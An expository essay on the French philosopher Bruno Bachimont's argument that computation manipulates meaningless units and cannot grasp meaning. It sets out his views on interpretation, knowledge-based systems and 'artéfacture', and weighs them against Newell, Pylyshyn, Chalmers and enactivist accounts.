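# Bruno Bachimont on why computation manipulates signs but cannot grasp meaning

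## Who is Bruno Bachimont, and what does "blind" computation mean?

Bruno Bachimont is a French philosopher and knowledge engineer who has argued since the early 1990s that computers manipulate signs without grasping what they mean. Knowledge engineers build computer tools for recording and using what people know. Bachimont argues against something close to what philosophers, after John Searle, call strong AI, the claim that a suitably programmed computer really understands and does not merely simulate understanding. He starts by defining computation as "blind" (*aveugle*), meaning that a machine can carry it out without interpreting the units it handles.

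Bachimont trained as a mining engineer and holds doctorates in artificial intelligence (1990) and epistemology (1996), according to *L'herméneutique matérielle* (Ferri, 2018), a review of the second thesis. Between the two doctorates, Bachimont worked in medical computing. *Nature, Culture et Artefacture* (Bachimont, 1993), written from a Paris unit of INSERM, the French national institute for medical research, discusses knowledge-based systems, which are programs that store expert knowledge as symbolic descriptions and manipulate them to reach a result such as a diagnosis. According to Ferri, this practical work led Bachimont to doubt the research programme behind it, which held that the knowledge in a sentence consists of the formal relations that structure its content.

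Bachimont obtained the habilitation, the French qualification for directing research, on 12 January 2004 at the Université de technologie de Compiègne (UTC). In the habilitation thesis, *Arts et sciences du numérique*, Bachimont (2004) argued that knowledge itself cannot be engineered, but the material supports that carry it can. Two books grew out of that work, *Ingénierie des connaissances et des contenus* (2007) and *Le sens de la technique* (2010). According to the career note in a reissue of *La politesse du numérique* (2018), Bachimont also directed research at the national audiovisual institute (INA), at UTC and at the science faculty of Sorbonne Université, and was a professor at UTC by February 2021.

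### A definition with the meaning left out

In the linguistic tradition Bachimont relies on, a sign has two sides. The signifier is the part one can perceive, such as the letters of the word "fever"; the signified is what those letters bring to mind. In *La complexité herméneutique à l'épreuve du calcul*, Bachimont (2021) describes the signifier as something present that refers to something absent, and says a sign works only if there is a movement from one to the other. A doctor makes this movement constantly when reading a patient's file. In *L'IA, le brin d'herbe, la caresse et le regard*, Bachimont (2020) defines computation (*calcul*) without any reference to this movement between signifier and signified.

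The definition begins with units, which need not be defined or broken down further. They need only be distinct enough for a purely physical procedure to tell them apart without ambiguity. The types of unit make up an alphabet, which must be finite or at least countable, meaning that its members can be listed one after another. Examples include the 26 letters, the 128 characters of ASCII (an old standard code for English text), and the pair 0 and 1. Each type can occur many times, and occurrences of the same type, such as two 0s in a file, are distinguished only by their position.

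Rules refer to types but act on occurrences. A rule prescribes what to do with any 0, and the machine applies it to a particular 0. The rule must not depend on what a unit stands for, and we must be able to conceive of a mechanism that would carry it out. Finally, the units need a space that fixes how they can be positioned relative to one another, such as a strip of memory or a board.

Bachimont compares all this to chess. "Rook" and "bishop" are types, a player's two rooks are occurrences, the rules prescribe how any rook moves, and the board is the space. A player who has never heard of castles or bishops is at no disadvantage, and a bottle cap can replace a lost rook as long as both players can tell it from the other pieces. The comparison is a little loose, because whether a king may castle depends on whether it has moved earlier, which can't be determined from its type or square. A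 full description of chess therefore also has to include some record of the game's state.

The Turing machine, the mathematical model of computation that Alan Turing published in the 1930s and that Bachimont cites as the standard version of the idea, does include such a record. It has a tape divided into squares, a head that can replace one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. The symbol under the head and the machine's current internal state together determine what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. (Turing's alphabet is finite. Bachimont's "countable" is more generous, though nothing in the argument seems to turn on it.)

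A small example shows what "blind" means. Suppose the tape holds three strokes, a plus sign and two more strokes. The rules make the head move right to the plus sign, replace it with a stroke, continue to the end of the row and erase the last stroke. Five strokes remain, and anyone who reads strokes as a tally will conclude that the machine has added 3 and 2. But some logic textbooks let one stroke stand for 0, two strokes for 1, and so on. On that reading, the same rules applied to the same tape turn 2 and 1 into 4, which is not their sum.

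Bachimont calls the units *calculi*, Latin for "pebbles", after the stones people once used for counting. On this view, computing means picking up pebbles and putting them down somewhere else. The units don't have to move physically. Erasing a 0 in one place and writing a 0 in another counts as moving it, because two 0s differ only in position and it makes no sense to ask whether the second is "the same" 0 as the first.

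Bachimont grants that an algorithm's computation may be blind in this sense even though its implementation is not, because designers make choices that steer what users can do with it.

### Why the emptiness is useful

In the 2020 article, Bachimont argues that the break with meaning makes computation both possible and powerful, and he is not criticizing computation for it. If a rule said to move the important words to the top of a page, somebody would have to judge which words are important. But if the rule mentions only distinguishable shapes, a mechanism can follow it as often as one likes and as fast as the hardware allows.

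Digital units are also general, because a unit with no particular meaning can be used to represent anything. Bachimont takes up a familiar comparison with money, which people can exchange for any commodity because it represents none in particular. Computers can similarly use digital units to manipulate any kind of content.

The drawback is that a calculation can mix things that do not belong together. Bachimont (2016), in *Traces, calcul et interprétation*, recalls that schoolteachers warn children not to add apples and pears. The warning is necessary because nothing in the numbers themselves prevents the addition. A program can combine bytes from a company's accounts with bytes from a photograph without distinguishing them. Someone who counts the words in a text treats a word from the title and a word from a footnote as equal strings of characters. The count will be correct, but it may be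 hard to know what we can learn from it about the text.

The meaninglessness of its units cannot fully explain computing's power, though. A machine that only copied its pebbles from left to right would be just as blind and nearly useless. Turing proved that one machine, with a suitable table of rules, can imitate every other. Meaningless units seem to be a condition for that result rather than its source.

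### The double cut

Bachimont (2015), in *Le numérique comme milieu*, describes a "double cut" (*double coupure*) that separates the digital from matter and from meaning. People regard the file on a hard disk and its copy on a backup DVD as the same file because both encode the same 0s and 1s, although the disk holds magnetic states and the DVD holds pits and bumps. Computation still needs matter of some kind, but, as Bachimont later put it, it keeps from matter only the possibility of telling units apart and manipulating them. The digital is also separate from meaning, in that a stream of 0s and 1s does not determine how it should be read.

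The byte 01000001, a group of eight binary digits, illustrates how computation is separated from meaning. As a binary number, it is 64 + 1, or 65. In ASCII, 65 is the code for the capital letter A. In a black-and-white picture whose shades run from 0 for black to 255 for white, 65 is a dark grey dot. The digits are the same each time, so a convention has to determine whether they stand for the letter or the dot.

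Bachimont points out that one can decode a digitised sound file as an image and project it on a screen. This is possible, though the result will be improbable and surprising. Raw telephone-quality sound takes 8,000 one-byte samples a second, so one second of speech would fill a picture 100 dots wide and 80 dots high. The picture would probably look like stripes or static. Bachimont's claim is that the bits can be read this way, which doesn't imply that every reading makes equally good sense of them.

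The convention for interpreting a byte lies outside the byte, but much of it can be elsewhere in the machine, in circuits and other bytes. An ordinary image viewer will reject a sound file because the opening bytes do not match any format it supports. On an older 32-bit Intel processor, 01000001 in the right place is an instruction that adds one to a register, a small internal store, whether or not anyone is watching. Bachimont's account allows for this. The 2018 article calls formats "institutions of meaning", conventions that people have fixed in technical form so that they can code an image knowing that it is one and get it back as an image later. That explains where the convention came from, but it leaves open whether a machine's response to a byte could ever count as reading it. The double cut alone does not seem able to decide that.

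### A technology that "posits only itself"

The 2021 article goes further and calls the digital *autothétique*, meaning that it posits only itself. This contrasts it with formal systems in logic, which consist of an alphabet, rules for forming expressions and rules for deriving some expressions from others. Such systems resemble computation, but logicians usually build them to characterise something. Gottlob Frege, who tried to derive arithmetic from logic, wanted symbols that would pick out exactly one domain, such as arithmetic. David Hilbert's formalism allowed the same symbols to hold of several domains, provided that each had the structure the axioms describe.

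For Frege, the numerals in "1 + 1 = 2" name definite objects, the numbers. For Hilbert, as Bachimont reads the formalist position, they apply to any collection of objects that behaves in the right way. Bachimont holds that the corresponding units inside a computer do neither, and that execution consists only of replacing one pattern with another.

A logician could object that people run Hilbert-style systems on computers every day, and that the symbols in a proof-checking program have as many interpretations as the same symbols on paper. Bachimont would presumably reply with the distinction that opens the discussion of *calculi* in the 2021 article, between what the digital is and what people do with it. Words such as "trace", "symbol" and "sign" describe the use. This position is coherent, but the contrast with Hilbert depends entirely on it, and anyone who thinks a mark is a symbol simply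 because of how people use it will see no reason to accept the position.

### From signs to pebbles

Bachimont put the point less strongly in 1993, when he still described computers as handling "signs and representations". In his account, these were signs only for the user, who gave them meanings external to the machine, while the machine treated them as syntactic forms without meaning. For example, a diagnostic program rearranged formal expressions, and a doctor recognised a diagnosis in the result. He called AI built with that recognition in mind *artéfacture*.

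The 1993 article accepted that programs have a content of their own. It set out a proposal by the AI pioneer Allen Newell that an expression represents something for a process if the process's behaviour depends on that thing. A function applied to "1 + 2" behaves according to the value 3, so "1 + 2" represents 3 for that function. Bachimont called this "computational content" and went on using the term. But the article argued that such content is different in kind from what a doctor understands by a symptom, and that no formal method reduces the doctor's understanding to computational content.

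Over the following decades, Bachimont's terms for the units of computation implied less and less meaning. In 2015 Bachimont wrote of a "digital symbol" defined only by the fact that one can manipulate it. A year later Bachimont described how the computer first processed numbers, then symbols, and finally became a universal medium whose discrete units are neither numbers nor symbols in particular. By 2018 Bachimont was calling the units signs that are no longer signs, because they are signifiers without signifieds. That description is hard to sustain, since a signifier is by definition the half of a sign that signifies something. In the 2021 article, Bachimont avoids the problem by no longer calling the units signifiers. The *calculus* "n'est pas un signe" ("is not a sign"), nor is it a formal symbol, and a sign that enters a computation is no longer even a signifier. The change was not perfectly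 steady, since the 2020 definition still uses the word "symbols", though empty ones.

In both 1993 and 2021, Bachimont holds that the machine runs without regard to meaning and that people supply the meaning. The later version drops the concession about computational content. In 1993, an opponent could ask whether such content might become meaning if it were rich enough, and Bachimont had to argue that it could not. The later definition leaves nothing in the machine that could become meaning. But a definition cannot establish that this is true, so the stricter wording simplifies the position without giving a new reason to believe it. That reason has to come from an account of what meaning requires, and in particular why it should require an interpreter.

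## Why does Bachimont think meaning needs a living interpreter?

Bachimont's account of meaning begins with tools and writing. In the 1996 thesis, as Ferri summarises it, Bachimont argued that all knowledge is the interpretation of a material inscription. An inscription is a physical trace, such as a page or a file, that someone can interpret. Bachimont developed this idea into the "theory of the support" (*théorie du support*), where the support is whatever carries the trace.

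In his 2004 habilitation thesis, Bachimont defines knowledge as the ability to perform an action in order to reach a goal. Objects can take over part of this ability. For example, with electric shears that run only while both hands are on the grips, gardeners don't have to remember to keep their fingers away from the blades. But the shears guide an action only if somebody follows their guidance, and to a person who ignores them they are mere matter rather than equipment.

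Written inscriptions guide thought in a similar way, and their material form matters because a page shows all at once what speech delivers one word after another. But Bachimont holds that an inscription has no sense of its own. It has as many possible senses as there are ways of restating it in context, and a dictionary definition is one of these senses, stabilised by a shared norm. In *Altérités de l'esprit*, Bachimont (2023) adds that an archive is no more a memory than a painted man is a man. It supports remembering only when a reader takes up its contents again.

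In 2004, Bachimont described interpretation as producing one inscription from another. A reader who understands a page restates it, and the restatement leaves a trace in the reader's own body. This definition alone does not exclude machines, because computers also produce inscriptions from inscriptions. Bachimont excludes them through a separate thesis, that the rewritings of consciousness count as interpretations "et non comme un mécanisme" ("and not as a mechanism"). He presented the whole theory, including this thesis, as a set of hypotheses for later research to confirm, refute or change. His 2020 and 2021 articles contain two arguments that might support the thesis, one about the direction in which interpretation works and the other about the interpreter's situation.

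### Does reading start from the parts or the whole?

Computation starts from fixed units, so anything larger, such as a word or a file, is an arrangement of those units. Bachimont calls this working from the local to the global, and argues that interpretation works in the opposite direction.

The idea comes from the linguist François Rastier, who sat on the juries for the 1996 and 2004 theses. Rastier (2017), in *De la sémantique structurale à la sémiotique des cultures*, treats the whole text as the basic unit of linguistics. On this view, a word is a passage of a text, and readers do not start with ready-made words and combine them. Even the smallest elements of meaning that a linguist identifies result from a reading. In an earlier article, Rastier concluded that the sense of the text determines what its words and sentences mean.

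Bachimont turned this into a distinction between two kinds of unit in 2021. "Technical units of manipulation" (*unités techniques de manipulation*) are the smallest things a system can handle in a given type of content, such as characters in a text or pixels in a photograph. A text editor can replace any letter, but it has no access to the dots a printer will use to draw it. "Semiotic units of interpretation" (*unités sémiotiques d'interprétation*) are the parts that a reader recognises as meaningful, which requires already understanding something of the content. We therefore have no reason to expect characters or pixels to correspond to meaningful parts. Bachimont thinks this is why engineers find it hard to build tools that pick out the meaningful parts automatically.

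The French word *avocat*, which is not Bachimont's own example, illustrates the difference. The same six characters can mean "lawyer" or "avocado". The neighbouring words do not always help. *L'avocat est véreux* means either that the lawyer is crooked or that the avocado has maggots in it, because *véreux* is ambiguous too. A reader settles both words at once by knowing whether the sentence comes from a trial report or a complaint to a greengrocer. Context can also change where a unit begins and ends. *L'avocat du diable* is normally a fixed expression, "the devil's advocate", but in a story where the devil hires a lawyer, *avocat* is a unit by itself.

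This describes reading well. It is less convincing as an argument about machines, because fixing the characters in advance does not fix how a program will treat a particular string of them. Suppose a program counts the legal words, such as *tribunal*, and the kitchen words, such as *salade*, in a whole document. It stores a 1 if there are more legal words and a 0 otherwise, and it checks that digit whenever it translates *avocat*. No step takes account of meaning and the characters were fixed in advance, yet the document as a whole determines how the program handles one word. The program is crude, but Bachimont's definition of computation allows subtler ones.

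In *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room* (1992), the philosopher David Chalmers made a more general version of this objection, directed at Searle rather than Bachimont. The paper defends AI research based on functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on a system's causal organisation and not on what it is made of. Chalmers distinguishes the tokens a program manipulates from the representations we interpret as standing for something. In the symbolic programs of early AI, the tokens are themselves the representations. A programmer could relabel the token ELEPHANT as APPLE and the program would run exactly as before. In a neural network, the tokens are nodes and connections that individually stand for nothing, and a representation is a pattern of activity across many nodes. Swapping the patterns for "elephant" and "dog" would stop the network from working properly. Chalmers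 therefore suggests that manipulating tokens can never give those tokens meaning, but that meaning might still arise at a higher level.

Bachimont and Chalmers agree that the units a machine manipulates are not the units that carry meaning. Bachimont infers from this mismatch that meaning lies outside the machine, while Chalmers would expect the same mismatch if meaning arose from the organisation of the tokens inside it. The objection shows that a system whose units come first can still have higher-level states that depend on context. It does not prove that a network's patterns mean anything to the network. At this stage of the argument, Chalmers calls something a representation only because we can interpret it as one.

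Readers seem to go back and forth between the letters and the context. In the 2023 article, Bachimont argues that readers need a fixed text to check their interpretations against. Alphabetic writing in ancient Greece recorded exactly what someone had said, so people could notice that they understood the same words differently. A reader who ignored the letters would be making something up.

Bachimont has an answer to the *avocat* program, because by "global" he means more than the rest of the document. In 2021, he wrote that even a large collection of texts remains local, because a system working on it cannot grasp what the collection leaves out, and the context that guides a reading lies outside it. For example, a reader can draw on having been in a kitchen, while the program has only counted words about kitchens. Bachimont may well be right, but his argument now depends on whether a machine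 can have access to anything beyond its data, and much less on the order in which machine and reader proceed.

### A blade of grass, a caress and a glance

In the 2020 article, Bachimont reverses the usual question and asks whether humans might be as stupid as machines. He argues that to show they are, someone would have to solve at least three "enigmas" by blind computation alone.

The first enigma comes from Kant, who thought that no Newton would ever explain a blade of grass by mechanical laws. Causal laws describe how an organ works, but we understand the organ through what it is for, and computation mechanises only the causal side. The second, the caress, concerns the body as we live and feel it, which Bachimont calls *chair* (flesh). Following the philosopher Emmanuel Lévinas, he says that I cannot caress someone without feeling a caress myself. The third enigma is that when two people's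 eyes meet, each knows that the other knows they are looking at each other, and so on without end. Bachimont compares this to reading and recalls Proust's remark that readers read themselves in a book.

Bachimont thinks that in all these cases the relation comes first and makes the things related what they are. Two people become the one who caresses and the one who feels the caress only through their contact. But in computation, the pebbles exist before anyone does anything with them.

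Bachimont admits that the enigmas remain enigmas for us too. To say that interaction comes first is, in his words, to name the problem that we still have to think about, so it is hard to see how much the enigmas can prove. If nobody has explained life or touch in computational terms, that supports his cautious conclusion that nothing allows us to reduce human beings to computation, but not the stronger claim, made a few lines later, that an intelligent machine is impossible in principle. The enigmas also may not all be equally deep. Kant wrote about the blade of grass in 1790, almost seventy years before Darwin explained how organs could come to serve functions without anyone intending them to. A naturalist could reasonably say that at least this enigma has been partly explained.

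### Here, over there and elsewhere

By 2021, Bachimont had replaced the enigmas with a description of what it is like to be in a situation. He calls the basic conditions of being in one *existentiales*, a term from Heidegger. They come with being human and alive, unlike circumstances that differ from one life to another. Bachimont also connects each part of Rastier's division into here, over there and elsewhere with something that living beings do.

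What is here calls for doing something. Bachimont's example is the tick studied by the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, which drops when a warm-blooded animal passes beneath it. What is over there calls for perceiving, and an animal that can move can turn "over there" into "here" by going closer. What is elsewhere is absent altogether, and only saying can make it present. A word can bring to mind a dead friend, next summer or a character in a novel.

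Each condition also gives living beings a way to share a world, through touch, looks or talk. The caress and the glance therefore reappear here, but the blade of grass does not. Instead, all three conditions now require life, since Bachimont describes a living being as one that stands at the centre of its own action.

Bachimont does not set out the argument step by step, but it seems to go as follows. A sign refers to something absent, and a thing can be absent only for a being that has a "here" and can miss what is not in it. A machine has only data in memory, so it has no "here". If a sensor detects a fire on a distant hill, the machine gains only another item of data, with the same status as data about the next room or about a fire in a novel. Programmers can label the items "near", "far" or "fictional", but the labels are data too. So for the machine, none of its data can refer to anything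 absent, and it therefore has no signs.

According to Bachimont, adding a description of the context does not help, because the description is itself data and has a context that it leaves out. He therefore concludes that "il n'y a pas de texte pour une machine" ("there is no text for a machine"). He understands a text, whether literary or administrative, as words addressed to someone who has to respond to them. For example, a summons is a string of characters on a court's computer, but the person who receives it has to decide whether to turn up.

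The point about context may not be enough to support Bachimont's conclusion. People can't describe their whole context either. Bachimont himself argued in 2004 that putting any knowledge into words relies on further knowledge that remains tacit, and that this regress has no end. People manage because they are in a context and don't need a complete description of it. But a robot is also in a context, at least physically, and can bump into a chair that is missing from its data. The regress is a serious problem for a machine that has only descriptions, but less so for one that can check them against its surroundings.

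### Do brains have anything more than data?

Bachimont considers the objection that humans are in the same position as machines, since our senses give us only brain data that stand in for what we perceive. He replies that there is still a phenomenological difference, a difference in how things appear to a conscious being. A person who touches another living being feels both touching and being touched at once. A machine could have one record for touching, another for being touched, and a rule connecting them, but it could only infer what a person experiences from the start, including the presence of someone else.

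This reply compares the person's experience with the machine's parts, and the contrast disappears if we describe the person's parts instead. Chalmers points out that a neuron fires or stays silent according to the signals it receives, whatever those signals are about, yet the brain has contents if anything does. No neuron notices that someone is there. If parts that notice nothing can make up a being to whom another person's presence is obvious, then a machine could have such parts and something could still be obvious to it. Bachimont could say that a living person understands things and a brain by itself does not, but a defender of machines could equally say that a whole robot might understand things even though its processor does not.

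Bachimont relies here on what he calls *évidence phénoménologique*, where the French word *évidence* means obviousness rather than proof. He describes the shared world and expects readers to recognise it, as phenomenologists normally do, without trying to derive it from anything more basic. Most readers probably will recognise the feeling of shaking someone's hand. But they can check only the human half of the comparison this way, because nobody has experienced being a machine. For the machine half, Bachimont falls back on the definition of data as tokens for blind manipulation, though his argument needed to go beyond that definition.

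Bachimont grants that people can always deny this *évidence*, in which case a machine would be equivalent to a human being and more than a simulation. But he thinks they would then have to give up the community of meaning. Perception would no longer be a form of exploration, nor speech a form of deliberation, nor action a form of experiment. They would also lose desire and *conatus*, a term best known from Spinoza for a being's striving to go on existing.

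This consequence may be a reason to hope that the denial is false, but it isn't a reason to think so. It also seems to follow from only some versions of the denial. Anyone who believes that people merely push pebbles around would have to accept it, but a functionalist can say that people really do explore and deliberate, and that a machine with the right organisation would too. The functionalist can keep the idea of a shared world while rejecting the idea that only living beings can share it.

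### Why should the interpreter be alive?

Bachimont writes that only what is "centré, donc vivant" ("centred, therefore living") can take something present as a sign of something absent. He is assuming here that anything centred is alive. A robot vacuum cleaner is not alive, yet in a modest sense it turns "over there" into "here" when its battery runs low and it drives to a charging station it has detected across the room. Bachimont does not settle the matter in the 2023 article, where he describes the living as whatever can have a context and so be at the centre of its action. If that is a definition, it makes a living interpreter necessary for meaning, but it leaves open whether someone could build a machine that meets it.

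Bachimont would presumably exclude the vacuum cleaner because it has no *conatus*. It returns to its station without wanting to continue existing. He can draw support from the enactive approach to cognition, which he referred to in 2020 for suggestions about the enigmas. Enactivists hold that things matter to an organism because it has to keep itself going. For example, sugar is good for a bacterium and poison is bad for it because the bacterium can die.

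*Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) takes three such conditions for language from the enactivists Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann. The speaker needs a body with its own abilities and history, and must take part in an activity that more than one participant regulates. The speaker's existence must also be precarious, meaning that its continuation depends on what happens and matters to the speaker. Precariousness makes Bachimont's *conatus* more definite. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) applies a related enactive theory to conversations with language models. It concludes that the human partner has to do more to keep the exchange going because the models lack true linguistic agency. This is close to Bachimont's view that people supply the meaning, although the paper still regards the exchange as linguistic in some sense.

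But enactive conditions do not necessarily exclude machines. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* treats each condition as something engineers can build into an artificial system and inspect. According to the paper, language-using agents without bodies take part in linguistic activity but lack the other two conditions, while some existing systems meet all three. Bachimont could object that an artificial agent's precariousness is just a number labelled "energy" that a program reduces from time to time. This objection is strong against a simulated agent but weaker against a physical robot, because a flat battery stops the robot whatever its data represent. Even so, the robot can carry on where it left off once someone recharges it, whereas an animal's death is permanent. Anyone who excludes the robot for this reason would have to explain why meaning requires the risk of a permanent end.

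## If machines do not understand, why does Bachimont not dismiss AI?

Bachimont never treated computation's inability to grasp meaning as a reason to give up on AI. In 1993, he argued that the field faced a dilemma. If AI is a science of the mind, it studies knowledge with formal methods that do not suit knowledge, and it ends up contradicting its own starting point. If AI is only programming, it loses the concern with knowledge that distinguishes it from other programming. He says that keeping only the code would discard what is valuable in AI along with what is flawed.

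The dilemma arises because doctors have two kinds of knowledge. They know how the salts in the blood balance one another, which scientists have described with equations and tested by measurement. A program that encodes these equations is as accurate as they are. Doctors also know which signs point to which diagnosis, but no equations cover this knowledge. Bachimont calls it "phenomenological" because it concerns things as people encounter them and describe them in ordinary language. AI researchers hoped that knowledge-based systems would enable computers to handle it.

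Bachimont wanted to keep this ambition because it would let computers help with problems for which no scientific model exists. But doctors reach a diagnosis because they know what the signs mean. Unlike the equations, the ambition therefore raises the question of why a machine that does not use meaning should reach the same diagnosis.

### How "1 + 2" can stand for 3

In *Physical symbol systems* (1980), Allen Newell described a class of systems that have and manipulate symbols but are entirely physical. He hypothesized that the symbols people use every day are of the same kind.

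By his criterion, "1 + 2" represents 3 for any function whose behaviour depends on the value 3. Bachimont explains that the expression has no meaning alone. It gets its meaning from an evaluator, the part of the system that works out values. Programming languages such as Lisp have the evaluator built in, so nobody outside the machine has to assign the meaning.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam had proposed something similar for minds. On this functionalist view, a doctor's belief that a patient shows signs of a heart attack is whatever brain state plays the right computational role, so a computer running the right program would have the belief too.

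However, this seems to credit every program with knowledge, even one that only doubles numbers. In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell (1981) proposed a level of description above the program. At this level, a system is an agent with goals, possible actions and knowledge. Its one main law is the "principle of rationality", under which an agent selects an action if it knows that the action will lead to one of its goals. Knowledge is whatever an observer can ascribe to the agent so that this principle yields its behaviour.

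For example, if I know that my opponent at chess wants to win and has seen that her queen can safely take my rook, I can often predict her move without knowing anything about her brain. Newell did not think such predictions always work. He mentions a story in which a princess knows that one door hides a tiger and the other a woman she is jealous of, and signals to her lover which door to open. Even if we knew everything she knows and wants, we could not work out which door she chose.

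Zenon Pylyshyn's *Computation and Cognition* (1984), which Bachimont quotes at length, connects this level to the machinery. What a pain indicates cannot move an electron, but a symbol can, because it is a physical pattern. Pylyshyn therefore required every difference in meaning that affects behaviour to correspond to a difference in the symbols. A procedure that does not grasp meaning can then give sensible results, because the shapes of the symbols mirror the distinctions that matter. We understand the system through its knowledge and explain it causally through its program.

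### Does this bring back dualism?

Bachimont agrees that we often cannot make sense of a system without describing it as a rational agent. But he objects to Newell and Pylyshyn treating the meaning we find this way as how the system's program appears to us. Because meanings have no causal force, they look for causes in the program, and so make meaning an effect of computation, much as a thermometer reading is an effect of heat.

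But functionalists also hold that a program is distinct from the material that runs it, since the same program can run on different hardware. According to Bachimont, they now have two orders of reality: physical matter, which obeys the laws of physics and which we learn about by measuring, and "symbolic matter", which obeys the laws of computation and which we learn about by interpreting. He concludes that computational theories of mind lead to a dualism of matter and symbol that contradicts the naturalism they started from, the conviction that there is only one, material nature.

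A functionalist does not have to accept this. Newell points out that engineers describe computers at several levels. They treat high and low voltages as bits, rows of bits as the contents of registers, and some of those contents as symbolic expressions. Each level has its own laws, but nobody concludes that a computer contains bits in addition to its voltages. Newell insists that the levels "really exist, as much as anything exists", and they can exist without being made of different stuff. Bachimont calls functionalism a form of materialism, because there is no software without hardware. He has found two kinds of explanation, which does not establish that there are two kinds of thing.

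Bachimont has a better argument against Newell's knowledge level in particular. Newell admits that no physical structure in the machine is the knowledge, and he defines knowledge by what an observer can ascribe to the machine. Knowledge then looks like an interpretation of the machine, which Bachimont thinks his opponents mistook for a natural phenomenon. Newell could answer that an ascription is a hypothesis that the machine's behaviour may refute. That seems right, and it means the observer can discover a real pattern. But a successful prediction does not show whether the pattern means anything to the machine.

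Bachimont's reason for denying that meanings are natural phenomena comes from Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology. When I walk around a house, I see one side after another, but I am aware of the same house throughout. The house as a single thing is the meaning of these partial views and is not a part of any of them. Husserl held that we can describe how such meanings form and combine, but that no exact science can do this for us. Bachimont adopts this as a premise. A functionalist could agree that describing an experience differs from explaining its causes and still think that the experience has computational causes.

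The 1993 conclusion is also narrower than Bachimont's later statements: AI should give up the dream of a thinking machine, "sans préjuger des autres approches" ("without prejudging other approaches").

### Designing for someone who understands

Bachimont resolves the dilemma by drawing on Kant. Organisms such as a blade of grass seem to call for explanation by both causes and purposes, and Kant gave the two different roles. Causal principles are "constitutive" because they determine how nature works. Purposes are "regulative", meaning that they guide us to think about nature as if it had been designed, without establishing that it was.

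For Bachimont, computation determines how an AI program works, while meanings guide the people who design and use it. Programmers cannot build anything out of meanings, but they need to know what users should be able to understand. He calls AI practised in this way *artéfacture*. A "semiotic" model first describes the knowledge as its users understand it, and a computational model then approximates that description in formal terms.

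For example, designers building a system for patients with chest pain might first ask cardiologists how they tell conditions apart. (Bachimont often uses diagnosis as an example, but these details are not his.) Before writing any code, they learn that the pain of stable angina typically comes with effort and eases with rest, while the pain of an infarction usually persists. They then choose a formal expression for each distinction and write rules, such as one that adds "suspect infarction" to the file when it contains "chest pain" and "persists at rest". When a doctor enters a case, the machine compares strings of characters and copies one of them. The doctor reads the result as a reason to worry and orders a blood test.

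If someone replaced every medical term in the program with an arbitrary number, the program would still perform the same computation. But it would fail by the standards of artéfacture, because the doctor would see only that 417 and 52 had produced 903.

This leads Bachimont to change the Turing test. In Turing's version, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, and the machine does well if the judge cannot tell which is which. Bachimont instead asks whether users can recognise, in what the system does, the knowledge they rely on to solve the problem. He says it does not matter whether the system is idiotic or intelligent.

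However, a program can be wrong even if users recognise their own knowledge in it. A doctor may find its reasoning familiar because it repeats a common mistake. A program may also be reliable for reasons no doctor would recognise. Bachimont holds that users can evaluate such a system only if it appears to handle their knowledge, and that nobody can validate it like an experiment in natural science. This is too strong for a program that assesses chest pain. A hospital can compare the program's assessments with later blood tests for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, without understanding any of the program's rules. But the modified test does check whether the doctor can follow the program well enough to notice when it should be overruled, which accuracy figures don't measure.

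### Machines that give food for thought

The 1993 article ends by calling the artefact a machine that gives food for thought (*donne à penser*) rather than one that thinks. Bachimont put this contrast in the subtitle of *Artéfacture* (1995) and used it again for his 1996 thesis. According to Ferri, Bachimont accepted in the thesis that formal systems are effective and rejected only the idea that they are models of knowledge. The theoretical aim was to understand how a computer artefact can lead to new knowledge.

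In *De la raison graphique à la raison computationnelle*, Ferri (2020) explains Bachimont's answer by comparing knowledge-based systems to books. A book is a support for knowledge, something people can use to learn what its author may not have known. Designers take a system's symbols from ordinary language, so users can read the formulas it generates, and some of these may express something new.

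The comparison draws on the anthropologist Jack Goody, who argued that writing made new ways of thinking possible, which he called "graphic reason". A list lets people gather scattered words, such as the Latin forms *rosa* and *rosae*, and notice a pattern of declension. A table relates items by their positions, so an empty cell can suggest that something is missing. Bachimont's example is Mendeleev's periodic table, which he says predicted uranium. Chemists had known uranium since 1789, but Mendeleev did use the table to predict gallium, so the example still works. A formula lets people reason by following its form without attending to its content.

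In the habilitation thesis, Bachimont proposed a "computational reason" (*raison computationnelle*) to succeed it. Writing turns speech, which unfolds in time, into an arrangement in space. A program is also an arrangement in space, but running it produces a process in time that can go through every case in a range of possibilities. Bachimont calls this "systematic exploration". In the chest-pain system, ten signs that may each be present or absent give 1,024 combinations. No cardiologist would consider them all, but a program can do so in an instant and list those for which two rules give conflicting diagnoses. The program does not understand the conflict, but the cardiologists who read the list may discover that they had never agreed on what one of the signs meant.

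Bachimont also pairs each of Goody's structures with a computational one, the list with the program, the table with the network, and the formula with the layer. A network is like a table whose cells communicate. A layer lets people work with a document on a screen while ignoring the calculations underneath, as a formula lets them ignore what its letters stand for. These pairings are looser than the general idea. For example, people drew networks on paper long before they had computers, and Bachimont's actual claim is that people get lost in a large network without calculation.

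By 2021, Bachimont applied the regulative "as if" mainly to reading results. He argued that because computation has nothing to do with interpretation, it can produce combinations of words and data that no interpreter would have put together. We treat these combinations as texts, as if the calculation had given them meaning. Any meaning the data have comes from their history, for example from the people who wrote the original documents. The results become texts again only when people discuss what sense to make of them.

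This changes the user's role. In 1993, designers began with a description of the users' knowledge, and users checked whether they could find it in the system. In 2021, the system may combine signs before anyone has planned what the combination means. Surprise becomes more likely, but users no longer have a description to check the result against, so they have more need of Bachimont's warning against "lazy interpretation".

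### What machines replace

In 2020, Bachimont argued that the debate about machine intelligence distracts from a more important one about work. Modern organisations break tasks into small steps and write procedures for them, so that the result is the same whoever does the job. Nineteenth-century factory workers sold their muscle power for use in a process they did not need to understand. According to Bachimont, office workers who move figures around a spreadsheet are in a similar position. Machines can replace people in such jobs without matching human intelligence, because the jobs have already become mechanical.

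This is plausible for form-filling, but it cannot be the whole explanation. In the same article, Bachimont defines AI as using unintelligent means to do what requires intelligence from us. If that is possible, a machine may take over a task that people never did mechanically. For example, computers beat grandmasters at chess, though the grandmasters did not play by following a procedure.

Organisations divided up work to manage its complexity. Bachimont thinks that replacing people with machines moves this complexity into the connections between tasks instead of removing it. Even someone who knows the data and the algorithm may be unable to follow a calculation with a vast number of steps, and its result may trigger other calculations before anyone has checked it. In his words, "les calculs deviennent inintelligibles dans un système incontrôlable" ("the calculations become unintelligible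 in an uncontrollable system").

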